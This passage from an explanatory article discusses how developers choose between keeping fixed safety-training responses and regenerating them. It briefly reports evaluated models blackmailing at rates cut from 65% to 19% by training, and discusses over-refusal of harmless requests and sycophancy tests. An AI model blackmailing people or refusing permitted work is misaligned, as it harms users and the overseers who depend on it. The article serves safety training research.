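The advice data also generalised better, as a model trained on it did better in Anthropic's broader automated assessment than models trained on the scenarios that resembled the test. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

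The study shows that prompts can also go out of date. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety prompts were ordinary conversations without tools, which had worked for chat models but did not prepare Claude to act on its own. New responses to the same prompts would not have fixed this. Anthropic has used the new methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, and generates the advice data with its most capable model at the time.

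### Choosing between fixed and regenerated data

The evidence for keeping existing responses is strongest when the guidelines haven't changed and the responses came from a recent model in the same family, as in Irpan and colleagues' jailbreak experiment. Fixed responses are also useful when no available instruction makes the new model respond well. In that case, gradient projection may reduce the damage from training on them, though there is less evidence that it works on models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

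The case for regeneration is stronger when the old responses came from a much weaker or unrelated model, or when the guidelines have changed. The new model must already follow the current guidelines, at least when they are in its prompt. If it doesn't, the developer can first train it with rewards based on those guidelines. People also need to read the new responses, because automatic filters miss faults they weren't designed to find.

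Refusals of the most dangerous requests rarely need to change, so a developer could keep those that pass a careful check. Answers to harmless requests are better candidates for regeneration, since López-Ávila and colleagues reduced over-refusal by replacing SafeChain's answers with the model's own.

If the choice is still unclear, the developer can train the new model on each set and compare the results. An extra SFT run and its sycophancy tests would cost less than $7 at Han and colleagues' prices, though the same work on a frontier model would cost far more. The tests should include requests that the old and new guidelines treat differently.
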